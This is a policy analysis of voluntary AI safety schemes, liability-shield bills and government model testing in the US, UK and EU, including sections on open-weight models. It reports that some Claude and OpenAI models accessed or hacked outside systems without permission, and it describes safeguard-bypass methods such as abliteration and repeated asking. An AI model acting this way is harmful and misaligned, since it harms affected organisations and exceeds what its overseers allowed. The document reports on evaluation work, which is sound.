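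To overcome the presumption, an injured person would have to prove that the company committed one of a list of serious failings, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction the verifier had ordered, and that this failing caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness that is not on the list would not be enough. Both points would have to be proved by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the one that usually applies in civil cases.

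California's 2025 presumption and Ohio's therefore have very different effects despite sharing a name. In the five-developer example, fees and safety work cost the careless large lab $23 million a year, so it joins only if the scheme removes more than 46 per cent of its $50 million expected liability. Ohio's presumption might well do that, but California's probably would not. Ohio's bill does include one strong check on verifiers. The Attorney General must revoke a verifier's licence if a product it approved causes the kind of material harm it was licensed to prevent, though the Attorney General may first let the verifier fix the problem. In July 2026, TechNet still described the Ohio bill as a proposal in its letter to the California Assembly committee.

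According to Fathom, which welcomed the vote, Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in 2026 in which expert organisations would check AI products against safety standards set by the state. Steptoe (2026), a law firm's list of state AI laws, also lists a Virginia measure on independent verification as enacted. Judging by its title, the measure assigns the subject to a legislative commission on technology.

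In 2026 Colorado repealed a safe harbor in its AI law for companies that followed a federal risk-management framework. The law concerned discrimination by automated decision systems, so the safe harbor had little to do with catastrophic harm from frontier models.

### Protection for the largest harms in Illinois

Ball's optional threshold would weaken protection for the largest harms, while an Illinois bill proposed protecting developers only in those cases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, applied to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. A developer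 would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

In return, the developer would publish a safety protocol on its website, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its own test results. It could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents. The bill required no outside audit, and it waived the publication duties for a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that followed its protocol until release and then neglected it would keep the shield unless the neglect was reckless.

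A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models and publish findings about the released ones. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre formerly called CAISI, signs agreements of this general kind. A developer that already had one with the right terms might have gained protection from billion-dollar claims by filing a certificate with the state, so the scheme would have rewarded it for oversight it had already accepted.

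OpenAI supported SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would impose reporting duties and make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The Senate extended SB 3444's deadlines several times before the bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

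### Federal proposals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, a developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish the model specification, including hidden instructions and any guiding document used in training. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of how the product is known to fail.

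The RISE Act's protection does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or use outside professional work. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it misses that deadline, it loses protection for any later injury the delay causes. The protection would override state law.

No official would examine the developer, so the bill relies on the public and on professionals who read the documents to notice problems. Immunity would offset the risk that the developer's disclosures help a plaintiff. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's office denied that the bill gave AI "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The bill was still in committee in June 2026,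 according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

OpenAI had made a broader request three months before Lummis introduced the bill. In a submission to the White House on a national AI plan, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a remade US AI Safety Institute. The government would learn about risks and capabilities and help develop testing standards. Participating companies would get easier access to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal (2025) described the deal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access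 to models.

The submission did not specify what test results a company would need, or what conduct would make it lose the protection. If access alone were enough, a developer could join without changing anything, as in the example with lax auditors. Preemption also works as a reward only if it is limited to participants. If Congress displaced state rules for every developer, companies could have the benefit without giving the government access.

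OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. The Commerce Department remade the institute in June 2025 and has since signed testing agreements, so the government gained some of the access without granting the protection.

### No bargain in force

None of these bargains appears to be in force for frontier developers in December 2026. The table lists what each one would have exchanged.

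| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Lawsuits or rules a member would escape | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's framework (2025) | Licensed private certifier, yearly | Tort suits over misuse by others | A paper; SB 813 used a similar model |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Designated private certifier | Injury and property suits, except over intentional misconduct | Law since September 2026, without the protection |
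| Ohio HB 628 (2025) | Licensed private verifier | Most injury and property suits over verified risks | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Nobody, or a federal agency if the developer chooses | Suits over catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| RISE Act (2025) | Nobody; the public can read its documents | Suits over errors in professionals' work | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |
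| OpenAI's proposal (2025) | Federal agency | State rules and liability for frontier models | Testing went ahead without the protection |

### Why developers might want protection

OpenAI has the clearest record of seeking relief. In its 2025 submission, it complained of 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year and named SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Ball describes SB 1047 as relying on negligence suits over harm that customers do with a developer's models. OpenAI was therefore seeking protection from laws that states might pass later. Fortune (2025) treated the request as a change of position, since OpenAI had earlier called for regulation.

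A year later, OpenAI supported SB 3444, whose liability shield would also have covered rare and enormous claims. The shield would not have affected a suit by the family of one person whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide, a case the California Senate Judiciary Committee raised when it criticized SB 813. It would have helped only a company with enough money to be worth suing over a catastrophe.

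Anthropic's choice of the rival bill is evidence against the idea that every rich developer wants immunity. Signalling theory would also predict this choice from a company that expects few lawsuits, since supporting liability costs it little and may cost its competitors more. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported a later Illinois law, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, so OpenAI was willing to accept inspection without legal protection. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens cannot sue under SB 315, so OpenAI's support for it shows less about the company's attitude to lawsuits.

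Even careful developers have reason to want legal protection, because their legal costs are hard to predict. Ball argues that some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to developers already, but that courts have yet to work out the details. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards, and the facts of whichever case came first would shape them. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* also describes state bills that would create new rights to sue, for example over intimate deepfakes.

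Ball adds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever can pay. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had contributed little to the harm. Plaintiffs would have the same incentive to sue any wealthy American developer whose models other companies build on.

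The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict much of the same behaviour. Both a careless developer and a careful one afraid of unfair lawsuits would support SB 3444. The wealthiest developers also tend to have the most capable models, so finding that rich companies lobby hardest would not show which explanation is right.

Developers' reactions to narrower forms of relief would reveal more. A developer that mainly fears paying for other people's mistakes should be satisfied with a rule that each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Anthropic would then owe little in the Manus example. A developer that mainly fears uncertainty should welcome a clear standard that someone else writes, with full liability for breaking it. It might also accept a compensation fund in place of lawsuits. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches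 victims, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury compensation programme. None of the proposals in the table includes such a fund. If a company rejected all of these options and held out for immunity, uncertainty or unfair targeting would be a poor explanation.

Researchers could also test for adverse selection in accident and claims records, using the method Finkelstein and McGarry applied to nursing-home insurance. If developers that joined for protection later caused more harm than outsiders of similar size and capability, that would suggest adverse selection, provided they had not become less careful after joining. With only a handful of frontier developers and few serious accidents, the comparison might take many years to produce useful results. Internal documents from lawsuits could provide evidence sooner, particularly if they showed what a company knew about its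 own models when it asked for protection.

California may provide a simpler test from 2028. A developer that hires a state-designated verifier there will gain no immunity, so it will probably do so to win customers' trust, please officials or have evidence of its care in court. If Ohio or another state enacts a strong presumption by then, researchers could see which developers undergo verification only where it protects them from lawsuits.

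## Voluntary schemes in force and which developers have joined

None of those bargains is in force, so a frontier developer in December 2026 can join only schemes that offer no immunity from lawsuits. The table covers seven of them. The promises of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and reports list its signatures under either name.

| Scheme | What a member does | What it gets in return | Who has joined | Notable absentees |
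| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments (2023) | Tests models, shares information on risks, protects model weights, reports publicly | No legal relief | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then nine others | xAI |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publishes a safety framework and holds back models whose risks it cannot control | No legal relief | 20 companies, including all the large US developers and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
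| CAISSI testing agreements (since 2024) | Gives US evaluators access to models, often before release | No legal relief | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Amazon and Meta, as of May 2026 |
| Cyber-testing framework under the June 2026 order | Gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before partners get it | Confidentiality, but no legal relief | Meant for closed-model developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Open-weight models, which the review leaves out |
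| White House accord (September 2026) | Sets up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | No legal relief | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Shares new models, usually before release | No legal relief | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Both companies' September 2026 models, reportedly at US request |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Follows detailed measures on transparency, copyright and safety | An easier way to prove compliance with EU law | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others; xAI in part | Meta |

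### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it might not cover the next release from a company that trailed the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left these commitments alone. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

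At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed another set of commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below it, and not to develop or release any model it could not keep below that point. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, these commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies therefore had to do almost nothing more to meet the standard.

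By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is only weak evidence of care. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. The commitments were so vague that a reader could not easily predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

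### Testing by the US government

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the centre now called CAISI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The centre later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. Evaluators from several agencies can take part, sometimes in classified settings. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary, so a developer with a bad result can decide what to fix.

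Taking part may since have become riskier for some companies. In November 2026 PBS News published an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The harm to a company from what inspectors may learn, *d*, is greater if the findings quickly reach officials who can restrict its products, especially if the company is on bad terms with the administration.

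Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate route led by security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Under the order, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often shortened this to 30 days before release.

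The order requires protection for the secrets developers share, which should lower *d*. But it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order itself. Under another clause, this part of the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

Industry influenced the terms before any developer had joined. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, and technology executives, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A shorter review makes joining easier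 for every developer but gives testers less time to find problems. The policy concentrates on cybersecurity and national security, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), so a developer could complete the process without anyone examining other dangers.

Officials finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The review applies only to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes the same account to people familiar with a meeting between officials and AI companies. Because the government excluded open-weight models, their developers did not have to decide whether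 to join.

The framework's terms are largely secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for its documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Because customers and investors cannot check what a company agreed to, joining does less for its reputation, and only officials can reward it for taking part or hold its absence against it.

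### The September accord and its deadlines

Unlike the earlier promises, the accord of 29 September 2026 calls for an independent outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, including whether the models break into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The outside auditor should assess the controls independently, and a board committee should receive reports from everyone involved. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

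Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A member that writes the terms is likely to choose ones it can meet. The entry condition treats the cost of reaching the standard, *g*, as fixed before anyone joins, but here one member helped set it.

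The terms have since become a little firmer. By 4 October Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the six companies agreed on a schedule with the force. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

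These pledges are still voluntary and have no deadline for completing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, so all six companies could be on schedule at the end of January without any auditor having assessed a model.

### When one government keeps a developer from another's scheme

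The British government's AI Security Institute has typically tested new models before their public release, but it has no legal power to demand them. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

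It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. If Politico's account is right, the company was staying on good terms with another government, and a British official who applied the logic of unravelling, in which silence implies bad news, would have been wrong to conclude that it was hiding something. A count of developers that did not take part is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each absence was the developer's own choice.

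### How the EU code rewards signing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a law, the AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure their systems against attack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is among the most capable. These duties apply to developers whether or not they have signed the code.

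The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting developers' duties under the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies until harmonised technical standards exist. A developer that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties in another adequate way.

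Suppose two companies, only one of which has signed the code, each test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The signatory can show that it followed the code. The other company has to explain its own method and persuade the Commission that it is good enough, and will probably have to answer more questions. The Commission can fine either company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although it must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount. Signing does not protect a company from private lawsuits.

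A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the code, so its choice depends on whether following the code is cheaper than devising and defending a different method. A company that intends to comply gains much more from signing than one that intends to cut corners, because the code's specific measures make failures easier to spot. In principle this should produce advantageous selection, with careful companies more likely to sign, although a careful company with an unusual method might also stay out.

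Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected in particular to the copyright terms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of full signatories in August 2025, along with some smaller firms.

xAI's partial signature shows something that a simple yes or no would hide, much as a customer's choice among insurance policies does. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the one on copyright, so its main worry was probably its training data and not safety inspections. Meta rejected everything, which makes its motives harder to read.

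Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure, but only for the preceding year. The code's easier method of proof is now more valuable, because a company outside the code must defend its own method before a regulator that can fine it. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

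### Why the large American developers join without legal relief

The next table shows which of seven large American developers joined each of the five schemes with known members. The CAISI column is current as of May 2026, and the EU column as of August 2025.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | CAISSI testing | White House accord, 2026 | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
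| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

The seven companies hold 28 of the 35 possible memberships in the five schemes, and xAI partly holds another. None of the schemes protects its members from lawsuits, so the leading American developers do not need legal relief to join. They must join for *r*, the reputation and official goodwill that members earn.

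Much of that goodwill seems to come from a wish to avoid something worse. In May 2026 people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). CAISI's new agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring clearance before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). These accounts of motive come from unnamed insiders, who have some reason to present their companies as responsible partners.

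The government's actions that summer made the threat more credible. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, after an export-control order, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The administration then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

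Officials had to approve the partners that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through the companies' own programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Semafor described the reviews under the June order as "nominally voluntary".

This kind of pressure can achieve what legal relief did in the five-developer example. Without relief, the careless large lab stayed out because joining cost it $23 million a year. Suppose the lab has annual revenue of $40 billion and expects that staying out would delay a product and cost it 1 per cent of one month's sales, or about $33 million. It would then join, and nobody would lose the right to sue. The threat has much less effect on a start-up with almost no sales, and it works only on companies that American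 officials can reach.

As with generous legal relief, membership under pressure is weaker evidence that a company is safe, even if risk coverage is high.

Pressure does not explain every choice. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord, and Meta refused the EU code even though breaching the duties behind it can bring large fines. Companies may judge that refusing a general pledge will have few consequences, but that refusing to let officials see a powerful new model could delay its release.

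The hope of avoiding regulation also plays a part. On the day of the accord, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). According to Basu, Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's leading advocate of slowing development, called it only "a start". Developers can sign the accord whether they want stronger rules or none.

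The burden of complying also matters. Of the seven developers, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose frameworks inspired the Seoul commitments, have an entry in every column of the table.

Meta joined the schemes that consist of public promises, but it rejected the EU code and had not joined CAISSI's testing by May 2026. This could mean that Meta was willing to make promises but disliked examination by officials. It could also reflect Meta's wariness of European rules and the fact that it often published its models' weights. The signatures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is better.

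### Do the companies that join behave better?

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it limited staff access to model weights. They looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

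The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. All 16 companies in the study had signed, so the gap is between early and late joiners, and there is no comparison with companies that did not sign.

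The gap has more to do with the kind of company than with when it signed. Inflection signed in July and scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Without it, the July group consists of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, and averages 74 per cent. The September group included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

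Wang and colleagues considered whether the July signatories had published more documents because they had more time. Both groups had more than 15 months, so they thought it more likely that the July signatories' existing business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the companies closest to the standard signed first. That would be advantageous selection, but it would not mean that signing had changed anyone's conduct.

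The scores are also a flawed measure of safety. Four of the 30 questions concerned labels that help people recognise AI-made images and audio, and companies that made no such models received the points anyway. Those four points are worth 13 per cent, the same as Apple's entire score. The scores can also be too low, because a company that protects its model weights well may refuse to publish the details and would then score zero for that protection.

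The paper also scores Palantir inconsistently on the security of model weights. The average for that promise is 17 per cent in the abstract, where Palantir gets no marks, and 23 per cent in the results section, where it gets full marks. Using the lower mark would reduce the September group's overall average from 44.6 to 43.3 per cent, so the main comparison would hardly change.

In 2023 the companies promised to work towards sharing information about risks with governments, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information, which they did through testing agreements with the US institute that became CAISI. Google and Microsoft signed such agreements almost three years after making the promise. Making the promise therefore did not mean that a company would soon let officials examine its models.

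A good score for disclosure does not guarantee good conduct either. OpenAI came first in the study, but according to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the September accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The study covered documents up to the end of 2024, before those warnings, so its scores were not necessarily wrong. But published documents would not have shown how executives treated the warnings.

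Accident counts are also hard to interpret. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents. All three signed the accord. These incidents are known because the companies reported them, so they don't show that signatories are more dangerous. A developer that had worse accidents but didn't disclose them would look safer.

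Even with complete reporting, there would be very few companies to compare. In May 2026, five of the seven large American developers had testing agreements with CAISSI and two did not. If each member averaged one serious incident a year, each outsider averaged two, and incidents occurred independently, the outsiders would look no worse per company than the members in about one year in five, by chance. Several years of records would help, but companies join and leave during that time, and their models change.

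Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined all five schemes, so if they improve, it is hard to tell whether CAISSI's testing, the EU code or a scheme that no government runs was responsible. xAI is the only one of the seven developers that did not sign the 2023 commitments, so researchers have only one non-signatory to compare with the other six.

Researchers also lack an independent measure of how dangerous each company is, which they would need to calculate risk coverage. CAISI's evaluations are the closest substitute. But CAISI needs developers to give it access to closed models before release, so it learns least about the companies that have not joined.

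## Open-weight, foreign and small developers outside the schemes

The seven companies in the last table are large, American and within easy reach of American officials. Other developers publish their models' weights, work from China or are still small, and an opt-in regime offers them less. Some could not meet its terms even if they wanted to. One company can be all of these things at once. Z.ai, the Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, publishes its weights and had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISSI went by the name CAISI until September 2026.)

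### Terms that open-weight developers cannot meet

A closed developer runs its model for customers on computers it controls, so it can watch for criminal use, filter dangerous requests, ban a customer, fix a weakness after release or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because strangers can then run copies on machines it cannot see. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. One technique, called abliteration, finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it.

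Ball lists seven tasks that a governance system should encourage frontier developers to do. An open-weight developer can do several of them. It can check its training data for tampering, research how to control its models, publish information about them and give them to a government for testing before release. But it usually cannot monitor how people use a model or guarantee that its safeguards will last. In the entry condition, *g* is the cost of reaching the standard, but no amount of spending will satisfy a rule that requires monitoring. A developer committed to publishing its weights must stay out of a scheme with that rule, however careful it is.

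Open-weight developers can accept testing before release as easily as closed developers can, and the testing matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released. Yet the US government chose to leave open-weight models out of its 2026 review of hacking ability.

The exclusion can cover some of a company's models and not others. OpenAI takes part in American testing, but in 2025 it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese rival released in November 2025, had fewer than 5 per cent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own.

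UK AISI mentions several benefits of open weights: users can run the models privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no company can change, and some safety research depends on having the weights. Ball judged in 2025 that for frontier models the benefits probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with the next generation.

The balance looked different by August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. But UK AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight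 models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

### What governments learn from published weights

A government can test a published model without anyone's agreement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so the company could not see the questions or adjust the model for the test. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute has also tested a Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. On 30 October 2026 it reported that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

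CAISI uses such tests to estimate how far a model lags behind the best American ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It assumed that each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(*θ* − *δ*). This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability increases. CAISI then chooses the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results.

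On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because DeepSeek's score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

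DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied that its model was only about two months behind the frontier. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any scores, and two of them used questions that were not public. On one of these, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A regulator relying on developers' own figures would therefore have thought DeepSeek's model was six months closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

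CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. When NIST published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI reports to him and may feel some pressure to rate foreign models poorly. Still, CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

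The 2025 evaluation also tested safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with a plainly criminal purpose that CAISI gave it. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser, although each task could run to 300 exchanges. The safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what it would accomplish.

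These results are a lower limit on what an attacker could get from GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not test a version with its refusal training removed. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly too, because it did not tune its methods to bring out their best performance.

The tests also come late. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September 2026, almost three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That would warn defenders earlier, but people could still make thousands of copies of the weights before the assessment came out.

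One test came before the weights were released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test included a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

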